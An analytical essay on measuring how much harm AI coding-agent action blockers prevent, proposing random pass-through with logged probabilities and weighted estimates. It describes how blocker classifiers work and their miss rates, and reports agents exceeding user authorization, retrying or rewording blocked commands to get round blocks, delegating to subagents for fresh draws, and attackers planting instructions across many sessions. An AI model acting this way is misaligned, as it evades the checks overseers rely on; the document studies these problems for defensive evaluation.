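# Estimating the harm an action blocker prevents by letting a known random share of flagged actions through

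## Why a blocker hides the harm it prevents, and what random pass-through reveals

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools to run shell commands, edit files and send web requests. An action blocker checks each action an agent proposes and stops those it judges dangerous. Several companies that sell coding agents now ship one, partly because the older safeguard, asking the user to approve each action, becomes less effective over time. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

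When a blocker stops a command, its operator doesn't see what the command would have done. A blocked command that would have wiped a production database leaves much the same log entry as one that would have wiped a scratch folder. An operator who needs to know how much harm the blocker prevents in a quarter, perhaps to justify its cost or answer an insurer, has only a count of stopped actions.

One remedy is to let a small random share of flagged actions run, with a known probability, and scale up the harm they do to estimate the harm all the flagged actions would have done. Statisticians have long used this kind of weighting, and payment companies such as Stripe have used it to evaluate fraud blocking. The method is limited when harm is rare or very severe.

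### How one blocker works: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation. The user's own rules settle some actions before they reach the classifier, and Claude Code approves most read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory without review. The classifier mostly reviews shell commands, network requests and calls to outside services.

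Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model goes over the same input again and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. That input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into an approval, and tool results, which might contain hostile text from a web page.

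By default the classifier blocks many kinds of action, including force pushes (which overwrite a code repository's history), production deploys and mass deletion of cloud storage. The agent receives a reason for each denial and usually looks for a safer route. These retries complicate any count of harm prevented. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a human has to approve actions again. In a non-interactive run there is no human to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

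A *flagged action* is one the blocker would stop if it did not randomize, and its *would-be harm* is the harm the action would do if it ran. Auto mode currently stops every flagged action, so would-be harm remains a matter of judgment. Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's sessions. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. That reading of the commands is believable, but a company picks such cases because they are striking. We can learn little from three of them about a typical block, where a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the action would have done any harm.

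### What the published figures count

The best-known figures for auto mode are error rates. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of benign calls. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. To measure misses, the company selected 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user authorized. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterward. The classifier let through 17% of these actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

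The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses (a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%) and because the set could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Even if both error rates were known exactly, they would not determine how much harm the blocker prevents, because that also depends on how often agents propose harmful actions.

If 1 in 1,000 of a million reviewed calls is harmful, a blocker with these error rates stops about 830 harmful calls and about 4,000 harmless ones. If 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it stops about 8 harmful calls and still about 4,000 harmless ones. The harm prevented differs a hundredfold even though the error rates are identical. Severity would widen the range further, since one deleted database can do more harm than many deleted branches.

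Anthropic's competitors report the same kinds of numbers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Auto-review, the blocker in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it in internal traffic and denies 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the coding company Cursor tested its own blocker on 6,122 labeled rows from internal sessions plus generated cases, and that in use it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. Both companies used synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in normal work. This is a sensible way to test a classifier, but it means the developer chose how many dangerous cases there were.

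Anthropic's largest experiment has the same feature. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more of these commands than human reviewers do, since it stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. People may be more careful with their own code than with a stranger's test project, so the human figure could be somewhat low. But Anthropic planted one command per tester, and approving it never ran anything dangerous. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many such commands agents propose in real work, or what those commands would destroy.

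Anthropic also looked at real harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade each one for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

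The gap compares auto mode with human approval, whereas harm prevented is a comparison with letting the flagged actions run. Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random, either, and people who hand approvals to a classifier may well give their agents different work. The published shares also cover only sessions that the pipeline had flagged, so the ranking could reverse if it flagged more sessions in one mode than the other. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. The published shares would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Those counts are invented, and the real ones may be much more favorable to auto mode.

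### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in machine learning, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released that defendant, and the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the difficulty to evaluators having to judge a decision system with records that the same system produced.

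A blocker that stops every action scored above a threshold is an extreme case because it leaves no outcomes above that threshold. A judge, by contrast, may release one defendant and detain another who looks just like the first, which gives a researcher something to compare. The blocker's operator can study the allowed actions, but those are the ones the blocker scored as safe.

Estimates extrapolated from the visible cases to the hidden ones can be badly wrong. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested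 patients, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Some of that drop could come from measuring a different outcome, because the untested patients had no test results and the researchers had to use later cardiac events instead. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an electrocardiogram still scored 0.680 to 0.709. The suspected mechanism is that doctors order tests for reasons the electrocardiogram does not capture, and a model trained only on tested patients treats those reasons as part of the disease. An operator who trains a harm predictor on allowed actions and applies it to flagged ones runs a similar risk.

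Assuming values for the missing outcomes is no better. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that record untested patients as healthy. An operator who counts every block as a harm averted makes the opposite assumption. If only 0.2% of flagged actions would do harm, that count is 500 times too high.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that accurate predictive systems sometimes fail to improve the outcomes they were built for. Among their examples, the firmest evidence of benefit comes from a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, which found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

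### Letting a random share through

With random pass-through, the blocker lets some of the actions it flags run. For each flagged action, it first sets a *pass-through probability*, *e* (statisticians call it a propensity), and records it in the log. It then randomly lets the action run with probability *e*, and otherwise stops it as usual. The flagged actions that run form the *pass-through holdout*, and the operator can see what they did.

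The draw doesn't depend on what the action is. If every flagged action has the same probability *e* of being let through, the holdout represents all flagged actions, apart from chance variation, and the rate of harm in it estimates the rate among all of them. If *e* varies, the operator can correct for this by using the logged values to count each observed harm 1/*e* times. Chang and Wiens point out that such weighting requires every case to have some chance of being observed, and that sharp thresholds tend to remove that chance. A random draw restores it. The operator also knows *e* and doesn't have to estimate it from data, a step where many observational studies go wrong.

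Blockers built on language models are already a little random. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others, then tightened the policy to make the classifier's verdicts more consistent. This accidental variation is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization, because nobody has recorded each action's probability of being allowed.

The obvious objection to random pass-through is that flagged actions really run, and some do damage. Operators have gentler options, each with a drawback. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a policy tool for coding agents with a "monitor mode" that logs a verdict on every tool call and blocks nothing, which in effect sets *e* to 1 for a trial period. During the trial, the operator can see the outcome of every call but takes on all of the harm. Once blocking begins,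 the operator can no longer see what harm the blocked calls would have done.

Running an agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, avoids live damage. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let every call an agent made run in a sandbox, then used the logs to work out what stricter blockers would have done. The paper advises companies to log under the most permissive blocker that is still safe, because a log made under a strict blocker lacks the evidence needed to judge a looser one. Whether sandbox results hold in live use depends on how closely the sandbox matches the real environment.

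No agent developer appears to have published a pass-through holdout from live use as of early December 2026. The accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor report none. Companies may run such holdouts privately, but they might hesitate to announce that they sometimes let a flagged command run on a customer's machine. The closest published work is *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), which randomizes interventions on agents, including the review of tool calls, in three benchmarks and uses the results to estimate how other intervention rules would perform. The researchers found their estimates accurate on one benchmark, a simulated retail help desk, where they could run each candidate rule many times to check them, but an operator with live customers can't check estimates this way.

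### The running example

In the example used from here on, a company's blocker flags 1,000,000 actions in a quarter. The company sets *e* to 1% for every flagged action and makes a separate random draw for each. If all the flagged actions ran, 0.2% would do harm. For now, each action is either harmful or harmless, and all harmful actions count the same.

| Quantity | Value | Does the operator know it? |
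|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions in the quarter | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Pass-through probability, *e* | 0.01 | Yes, the operator sets it |
| Share of flagged actions that would do harm | 0.2% | No |
| Number of flagged actions that would do harm | 2,000 | No |
| Flagged actions that run | about 10,000 | Yes |
| Harmful actions among those that run | about 20 | Yes, if someone detects the harm |

A harm rate of 0.2% among flagged actions, low as it may look, is about what Anthropic's published error rates would produce if 1 in 100,000 reviewed calls were harmful, as in the second case above. At those rates, a million flagged actions would come from roughly 250 million reviewed calls. The real harm rate for any particular product could be far higher. The blocker would otherwise have stopped the 20 or so harmful actions in the last row, and the company accepts that damage in exchange for the estimate.

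## Define harm prevented, then randomize and log to match

The running example assumes that a stopped action does no harm. But agents usually carry on after a block, and what they do next can be harmful. Before randomizing, an operator therefore has to decide what counts as harm prevented.

Each flagged action has two of what statisticians call *potential outcomes*. *Y*(1) is the action's would-be harm, meaning the harm that results if it runs. *Y*(0) is the harm that results if the blocker stops it, including harm from whatever the agent does instead. The harm prevented by blocking the action is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If an agent is blocked from deleting a table with one command and deletes it with another, both outcomes are equally bad, so the block prevents no harm.

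Nobody can observe this difference for a single action, because the action either runs or doesn't. The operator observes *Y*(1) for the actions randomly assigned to the holdout and *Y*(0) for the rest, which is enough to estimate the average of each.

Counting every block as a harm averted can overstate the harm prevented, even when every blocked action is prohibited. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents the same prompts in two versions of a simulated bank, one that blocked transfers over a limit and one that let them settle. In scenarios that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited transfers 82% of the time when the bank blocked them, but completed prohibited transfers only 41% of the time when it didn't. The model is old and the simulated bank was simple, so the twofold difference probably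 won't carry over to other agents.

### What agents do after a block

*Y*(0) is zero if the agent finds a safe route or gives up. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives an instruction not to work around a block, and Anthropic says a mistaken block usually results in a single retry.

Benchmarks suggest that whether an agent recovers from a block depends heavily on whether the block was right. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against people who try to manipulate them in conversation, compares two blockers. The first stopped 7.1% of the calls it checked, almost all of them in adversarial episodes, and 91.7% of the blocked episodes still ended in the correct safe state. The second stopped 32.2% of calls, and only 64.6% of its blocked episodes recovered. In 101 benign episodes, the second blocker never approved a call that the user had authorized, and 100 of those episodes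 failed. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows the same pattern on much smaller numbers. The agent went on to achieve what the user had authorized in 12 of the 13 cases where a blocker stopped an unauthorized action, but in none of the 9 where it stopped an authorized one.

Lost work of this kind matters, but an operator should record it as a separate outcome and keep it out of *Y*(0). Otherwise it can outweigh the damage the blocker exists to prevent. In the running example, 998,000 of the million flagged actions are harmless. If needlessly blocking one of them did even 1/500 as much damage as a harmful action, the lost work would cancel out almost all the harm prevented. An operator may well want to compare the two, but the comparison is easier to follow when each has its own total.

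Interventions can also cause failures. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) ran agents on the same tasks from identical starting points, with and without an intervention triggered by predicted failure. In one set of runs, the intervention saved 7 tasks that would have failed and caused 11 to fail that would have succeeded. It was meant to prevent task failure rather than dangerous actions, but a blocker interrupts an agent in much the same way.

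In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) report the fullest comparison for a coding agent. They gave Claude Code 100 software tasks, each with a planted trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They ran each task three times with their guardrail and three times without it, using a fresh container for every run. Three reviewers then judged how the guardrail had affected each of the 300 guarded runs.

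| Effect of the guardrail | Guarded runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe, and legitimate work lost | 1 |

So the guardrail made 129 runs safer and had only adverse effects on 32. AgentGuard gives the agent 15 written rules to read but doesn't intercept anything, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a blocker would do. Every task contained a trap, which makes safety gains far more common than they would be in ordinary work. The reviewers could also see which runs had the guardrail, because its rules appeared in the transcript.

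The table relies on judgment in another way. Dai and Wang counted abnormal behavior in 207 unguarded runs and 80 guarded ones, a drop of 127. The reviewers' run-by-run verdicts give a net gain of 122 (129 runs made safer, 7 made less safe). The two figures can differ because the same agent behaves differently each time it attempts a task. No guarded run therefore has an exact unguarded counterpart, though comparing totals doesn't require one.

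### Gross harm, net harm and the cost of randomizing

*Gross would-be harm* is the sum of *Y*(1) over all flagged actions, which is the harm if every one of them ran. *Net harm prevented* is that total minus the sum of *Y*(0), the harm that still happens after blocks. Both describe a strict blocker, which stops everything it flags. A blocker that lets a share *e* of flagged actions through prevents, on average, only a fraction 1 − *e* of the net harm.

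The table below shows these for the running example, first assuming that blocks never lead to harm, then assuming that 0.02% of them do because the agent finds a harmful workaround.

| Total for the quarter | Blocks never lead to harm | 0.02% of blocks lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gross would-be harm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Net harm prevented by a strict blocker | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Net harm prevented by the randomized blocker | 1,980 | 1,782 |

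The difference between 1,980 and 2,000 is the harm done in the holdout. A company that wants to know how much harm its blocker prevented last quarter should use the randomized figure, 1,980. A company deciding whether a strict blocker is worth its cost needs the strict figure, 2,000.

An operator who never looks at what happens after blocks can estimate only the gross figure, and should label it as gross. *Y*(0) is in some ways easier to measure than *Y*(1), because 99% of flagged actions are blocked. In the second column, about 990,000 blocks would be followed by about 198 harmful workarounds. These are hard to notice because each looks like a separate and perhaps unflagged action later in the session. The operator needs to trace harm back to the block that prompted it, and to follow passed and blocked actions for the same length of time.

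Even perfect follow-up can't show in how many individual cases blocking made things worse. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this number depends on how the outcomes with and without blocking are related within each case, and no data set records both outcomes for the same case. In the second column, blocking might have prevented 1,800 harms and caused none, or prevented 2,000 and caused 200, and the log would look the same. Li, Wu and Shi assume how strongly the two outcomes are linked and advise varying that assumption to see how much the answer changes. The total harm prevented depends only on the average outcomes with and without blocking.

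All of these totals exclude harm from actions the blocker didn't flag. The dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier misses would run with or without it, so they don't change the amount of harm it prevents. An agent with information about the blocker may also propose different actions from the start. The estimate misses this indirect effect because the holdout covers only actions the agent did propose.

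### Choosing what to randomize

*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that most online experiments randomize users. Some randomize whole business accounts, because colleagues must see the same features, and others randomize single page views. The main options for a blocker are to randomize by attempt, action or session.

Randomizing each attempt separately overestimates harm because agents retry. With a fresh 1% draw on every attempt, an action that the agent tries up to 20 times has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of running. If the agent tried each of the 2,000 harmful actions in the running example up to 20 times, about 364 would run instead of 20. Counting each one 100 times to correct for the 1% rate would give an estimate of 36,400 harmful actions, which is 18 times too high.

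Auto mode's limit of 3 blocks in a row would hold an immediate string of retries to about 3%, but even a few retries distort the estimate. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a blocker that checks tool calls against formally written rules, using five small open models on simulated customer service tasks. When the blocker gave no reason for a denial, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, or 1.6 attempts each. When it named the broken rule and offered a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, or 1.4 each. Counting every attempt as a new flagged action would make the estimate roughly 60% too high in the first case and 40% in the second.

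The remedy is to make one random draw for each action within a session and reuse it for every retry. Large experiment platforms already do this for users. At Meta, each test has its own random number, called a salt, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). The platform joins the salt to a user's identifier and puts the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number determines the user's group. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) presents PlanOut, a Facebook tool that works in a similar way.

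A blocker can hash a secret salt together with the session identifier and a description of the action, scale the hash to between 0 and 1, and let the action run if the result is below *e*. The operator should also keep the first attempt's value of *e* for any retries. Otherwise, if *e* depends on the blocker's score and a retry scores higher, the same hash might pass the second time.

Agents seldom retry an action with identical text, and a hash of the exact command would give `rm -rf data` and `find data -delete` separate draws. Describing the action by its type of operation and target (delete, the data folder) gives both commands the same draw, but too broad a description makes unrelated deletions share one as well. Subagents should inherit the session identifier of the agent that started them. Otherwise, an agent could get a new draw by handing the task to a subagent.

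The blocker may also block an action and later allow a retry, perhaps because the user has since authorized the action. Any harm that follows belongs to *Y*(0), because it happened after a block.

#### Actions that do harm together

Fixing the draw per action leaves a second problem when flagged actions depend on each other. The standard definition of potential outcomes assumes *no interference*, meaning that the outcome for one unit depends only on that unit's own draw (Saco, 2026, *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*).

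An agent can easily break this assumption. Suppose it copies customer records into a temporary folder and then uploads the folder to a public site, and the blocker flags both steps. Neither step does harm alone. With separate 1% draws, both steps run in only 1 of 10,000 cases, so the operator has to count each observed leak 10,000 times. If a quarter contained 1,000 such pairs, the operator would expect to see 0.1 leaks. The estimate would be zero in about nine quarters out of ten and 10,000 in most of the others.

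With one draw for the whole session, both steps run 1 time in 100. The operator would see about 10 leaks and count each 100 times. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes the same remedy for experiments on social networks, where assigning whole clusters of connected people keeps any particular combination of assignments from becoming very unlikely. The advantage grows with the length of the chain. Three dependent steps with separate draws would need a weight of a million, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the variance of such multiplied weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

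With a session draw, a chosen session has, in effect, no blocker, so two flagged actions can both harm the same customer on the same afternoon. Harms also cluster within sessions, which makes the estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent harms. Twenty harms from 5 sessions are not much more informative than 5 harms from 5 sessions.

The two designs also measure different things. With separate draws, *Y*(1) is the harm an action does when it runs while nearly every other flagged action in the session stays blocked. Adding up these values would count the leak above as zero, because neither step is harmful alone, and would count the loss of a database twice if the agent proposed two ways of deleting it. A session draw compares a session in which all flagged actions run with one in which none do, which is closer to what people usually mean by the harm a blocker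 prevents.

Session draws therefore suit agents that take long chains of related steps, if the operator can tolerate an occasional unprotected session. Separate draws are less risky and work well where most flagged actions are harmful or harmless on their own. The running example uses separate draws and counts each of the million flagged actions once, however often the agent retries it.

### What to log, and how to check it

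Weighting logged outcomes works only if the records of actions, probabilities and outcomes are complete, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. These records are easy to get wrong. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that used randomized choices to learn which news stories to show on the MSN homepage. Editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the service's choice. A typical logging system would record the editors' story with the probability of the service's original choice.

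A blocker's log can be wrong in the same way. If the random draw lets an action through but a sandbox rule or a human later stops it, the log shows a passed action that did no harm. The operator needs to record whether the action ran, and ideally apply any such rules before the draw.

These are the fields to write at the moment of decision:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Session identifier and description of the action | Merging retries and linking later reports of harm |
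| Copy of everything the blocker saw | Rescoring the action later with another blocker |
| Blocker's score and verdict | Confirming that the action was flagged |
| Pass-through probability, *e* | Weighting the outcome |
| Number drawn, and which salt produced it | Replaying the draw |
| Blocker version and time | Separating periods with different rules |
| Whether the action ran (added afterward) | Finding overrides |

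The log must store a copy of the input itself. Agarwal and colleagues saw systems that stored a pointer to a database entry, which another process later changed, so the logged input no longer matched what the system had seen. The logged *e* should be the value used in the random draw. If a safety rule sets *e* to zero for actions on production databases, the log should show zero for those actions, even if the default is 1%. The holdout can't measure the harm prevented by blocking them.

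A small error in a small probability greatly distorts the estimate. If the log shows 1% and the true chance was 1.5%, the estimate comes out 50% too high. The same half-point error at a probability of 50% would shift it by only 1%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) call verifying these probabilities one of the most critical steps in their work on a commercial search engine (*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*). One of their methods is to log the random seed and replay each decision. With a hashed draw, a reviewer can recompute the hash for every flagged action and check that the right ones ran.

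They also recommend comparing how often an outcome of the draw occurred with how often the logged probabilities imply it should have. In the running example, the company expects 10,000 actions to run. Chance alone moves that count by about 100 in a typical quarter, so a total below 9,800 or above 10,200 probably means something is broken.

A related check, used on advertising logs in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), is that correctly logged weights should average 1 over all the cases. For a blocker, the sum of 1/*e* over the actions that ran should therefore be close to the number flagged. This repeats the previous check when *e* is the same for every action, but when *e* varies it can find faults that a simple count misses.

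Suppose that half of the million flagged actions have an *e* of 10% and half have 0.1%, and that a bug lets the second group through at only half the logged rate. The company expects 50,500 actions to run and sees about 50,250. That shortfall is barely larger than the usual chance variation of about 213, so nobody would notice it. The weights, however, add up to about 750,000 instead of a million, a gap 11 times as large as chance would normally produce.

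Saco suggests a similar comparison within bands of probability, which would show about 250 passes in the low band instead of 500. The comparison is worth repeating by blocker version, tool and customer, since a fault may affect only one of them. Saco also warns that such checks can reveal serious faults but can't certify that the logging is correct.

A destructive command might take down the machine that keeps the log and erase its own record, and none of the counts would reveal the loss. If the records of all 20 harmful actions in the holdout were lost this way, the company would count 9,980 passes instead of 10,000, a difference well within normal variation, and estimate that its blocker prevented nothing. The blocker should therefore write the record to a separate system before the action runs.

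### Late, missed and mistaken reports of harm

The company notices a broken build within minutes but may take weeks to discover a leaked password. If it computes its estimate on the last day of the quarter, it will underestimate the harm from actions in the final weeks, especially harm that takes longer to discover.

Agarwal and colleagues handled delayed outcomes by waiting a fixed time after every decision and recording a default outcome if none had arrived. MSN waited 10 minutes for a click. A blocker's operator might wait 30 days after each action and count it as harmless if no one has reported harm by then. The estimate then covers only harm reported within 30 days, and the operator should state this limit with the figure.

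Mistakes in judging harm matter more because harmful actions are so rare. About 9,980 of the 10,000 passed actions in the running example are harmless. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of those harmful, they add 10 false cases to the 20 real ones, and the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If they also miss a fifth of the real cases, they report 26 cases, 16 of them real, and the estimate is 2,600 because the two kinds of error happen to partly cancel.

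A careful second look at the 26 reports would take little time and find the false cases. Removing only those would leave an estimate of 1,600, which is too low. The 4 missed cases are among the 9,974 actions with no report, and a random audit of 1,000 of those would probably find none. A better approach is to plant harmful actions in test environments and measure what share the reviewers catch. The holdout is also only 10,000 actions a quarter, or about 110 a day, so the company could save a snapshot of the affected files or database before each action runs and compare it with the state afterward.

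If the company examines what happens after passed actions much more closely than what happens after blocked ones, it will find a larger share of the harm in *Y*(1) than in *Y*(0) and overstate the difference. It should examine what happens after a random sample of blocked actions with the same care.

Using a language model as the reviewer saves labor, but its judgments need checking. Sankar and colleagues used one to judge whether agents had broken the rules of simulated companies, then audited 88 episodes it had marked as violations. In some of these, the model had ignored evidence available to the blocker. For example, it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Any reviewer, human or model, should judge the outcome without seeing the blocker's score or reasons, because either might lead the reviewer to find the harm the blocker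 predicted.

### When agents or attackers learn of the pass-through

The estimate assumes that the holdout changes which actions run but not which actions anyone proposes. The assumption could fail if agents, or people trying to misuse them, learn that some flagged actions get through.

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with loans. A bank turns down an applicant and explains what would improve the application, and the applicant changes some details and applies again. The mix of applications therefore depends on the bank's rules, so a bank can go wrong if it uses past applications to predict how new rules would perform. The method relies on the bank having seen each application before the applicant changed it, which makes it possible to model how people respond to advice and correct for it.

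A blocker that explains its denials creates the same situation, so its operator should keep the first version of every action as well as any rewritten versions. The full correction would be hard to apply here because it assumes that each applicant reapplies at most once, chooses only among the changes the bank suggested, and faces a burden of a known general form in making them. A coding agent may try many times and make changes the blocker didn't suggest.

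Fixing the draw removes most of the reward for persistence, because retrying the same action never triggers a new draw. Passed actions should also look the same to the agent as ordinary allowed ones. If flagged actions occasionally succeed and help finish the task, training a new model on holdout sessions could teach it to attempt such actions more often, so it would be safer to leave those sessions out of the training data.

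Attackers who can start many sessions are harder to deter. Someone who plants the same malicious instruction in 1,000 sessions can expect about 10 of the resulting actions to pass a 1% holdout, even if the blocker flags every one. The holdout increases risk proportionally more when the blocker rarely misses. Auto mode's classifier already missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, and a 1% holdout would raise the share that get through only to about 6.6%. For an attack that the blocker misses 0.1% of the time, the same holdout would raise that share to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase.

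The extra attempts also change what the estimate means. If news of the holdout attracted 1,000 additional harmful attempts in a quarter, about 10 more would run and the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. The higher estimate would be accurate for the quarter, but a third of the harm it counts as prevented would come from attempts made only because of the holdout.

A company can tell its customers about the holdout and its rate while keeping the salt secret, so that no one can work out which actions will pass. To detect whether the holdout changes behavior, the company can set *e* to zero for a random group of accounts and compare how many flagged actions come from that group and from the other accounts. This comparison could miss an attacker who can't tell the groups apart and so sends more flagged actions from both. The company should therefore also compare the rate of flagged actions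 before and after the holdout began.

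## Compute the weighted estimate and see how its error grows

In the running example, 20 of the roughly 10,000 flagged actions that ran did harm. Because *e* is 1%, each of these harms stands for 100 among all the flagged actions, so the company estimates gross would-be harm at 20 × 100, or 2,000.

The same method works when *e* differs between actions. Let *R* be 1 if the draw lets an action run and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the sum, over all flagged actions, of

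*R* × *Y*(1) / *e*

A blocked action has an *R* of 0 and adds nothing to the estimate, so the operator doesn't need to know what harm it would have caused. An action that ran adds its harm divided by its own *e*.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is the basic form of *inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) and comes from survey sampling. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that a survey should give more weight to people it was less likely to reach. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson showed that dividing by the probability of being sampled gives an unbiased estimate.

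### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average, over all the ways the random draws could have turned out, equals the true value. Take one flagged action. With probability *e* it runs and adds *Y*(1)/*e* to the estimate, and with probability 1 − *e* it adds nothing. Its average contribution is

*e* × *Y*(1)/*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0 = *Y*(1)

which is its own would-be harm. Adding up these averages for all the flagged actions gives the gross would-be harm.

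The proof requires only that every flagged action has a positive *e* and that the log records that *e* correctly. It makes no assumptions about which actions are harmful or how bad they are.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), checked the result on nine public data sets with every outcome known. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case, computed the weighted estimate, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates showed no bias. But each outcome's chance of staying visible was between 1 in 26 and 1 in 4, so the experiment didn't test probabilities as small as 1%.

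Weighting is much less reliable if the operator has to estimate the probabilities afterward. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested weighted estimates on simulated logs. The estimates failed in 6.3% of the test settings when Li used the exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% when Li estimated the probabilities from the data.

### Estimating net harm

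The estimate of 2,000 is for gross harm. To estimate net harm prevented, the operator also needs the harm that follows blocks, weighted the same way. A blocked action had a probability of 1 − *e* of being blocked, so the operator divides its *Y*(0) by 1 − *e*. The estimate of net harm prevented is the weighted harm from passed actions minus the weighted harm from blocked ones. *Inference with weights* (2025) includes an estimator of this form.

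In the last section's example with workarounds, the company sees about 198 harms after blocks. Dividing by 0.99 gives 200, so a strict blocker would prevent an estimated 2,000 − 200 = 1,800 harms on net.

### How far off the estimate is likely to be

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one quarter. With the same 2,000 harmful actions, the draw might have let 14 or 27 run, and the company would have reported 1,400 or 2,700.

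The size of this variation follows from the formula. *R* is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability *e*, so its variance is *e*(1 − *e*). The action's contribution is *R* multiplied by the fixed number *Y*(1)/*e*, and multiplying a random quantity by a fixed number multiplies its variance by that number squared. The variance of the contribution is therefore

*Y*(1)²/*e*² × *e*(1 − *e*) = *Y*(1)² × (1 − *e*)/*e*

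Because each action has a separate draw, the variance of the whole estimate is the sum of these terms over all flagged actions. The standard error is the square root of that sum.

In the running example, each of the 2,000 harmful actions has a *Y*(1) of 1 and adds 0.99/0.01, or 99, to the variance. The variance is therefore 198,000 and the standard error is 445, which is 22% of the true value. The table shows how this changes with *e*.

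| Pass-through probability, *e* | Harms expected in the holdout | Amount each adds to the estimate | Standard error | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 134 | 7% |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 445 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 1,413 | 71% |

When *e* is small, the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of harms the operator expects to see in the holdout. Cutting *e* to a tenth of its value therefore makes the error a little more than three times as large, but it also prevents nine-tenths of the harm in the holdout.

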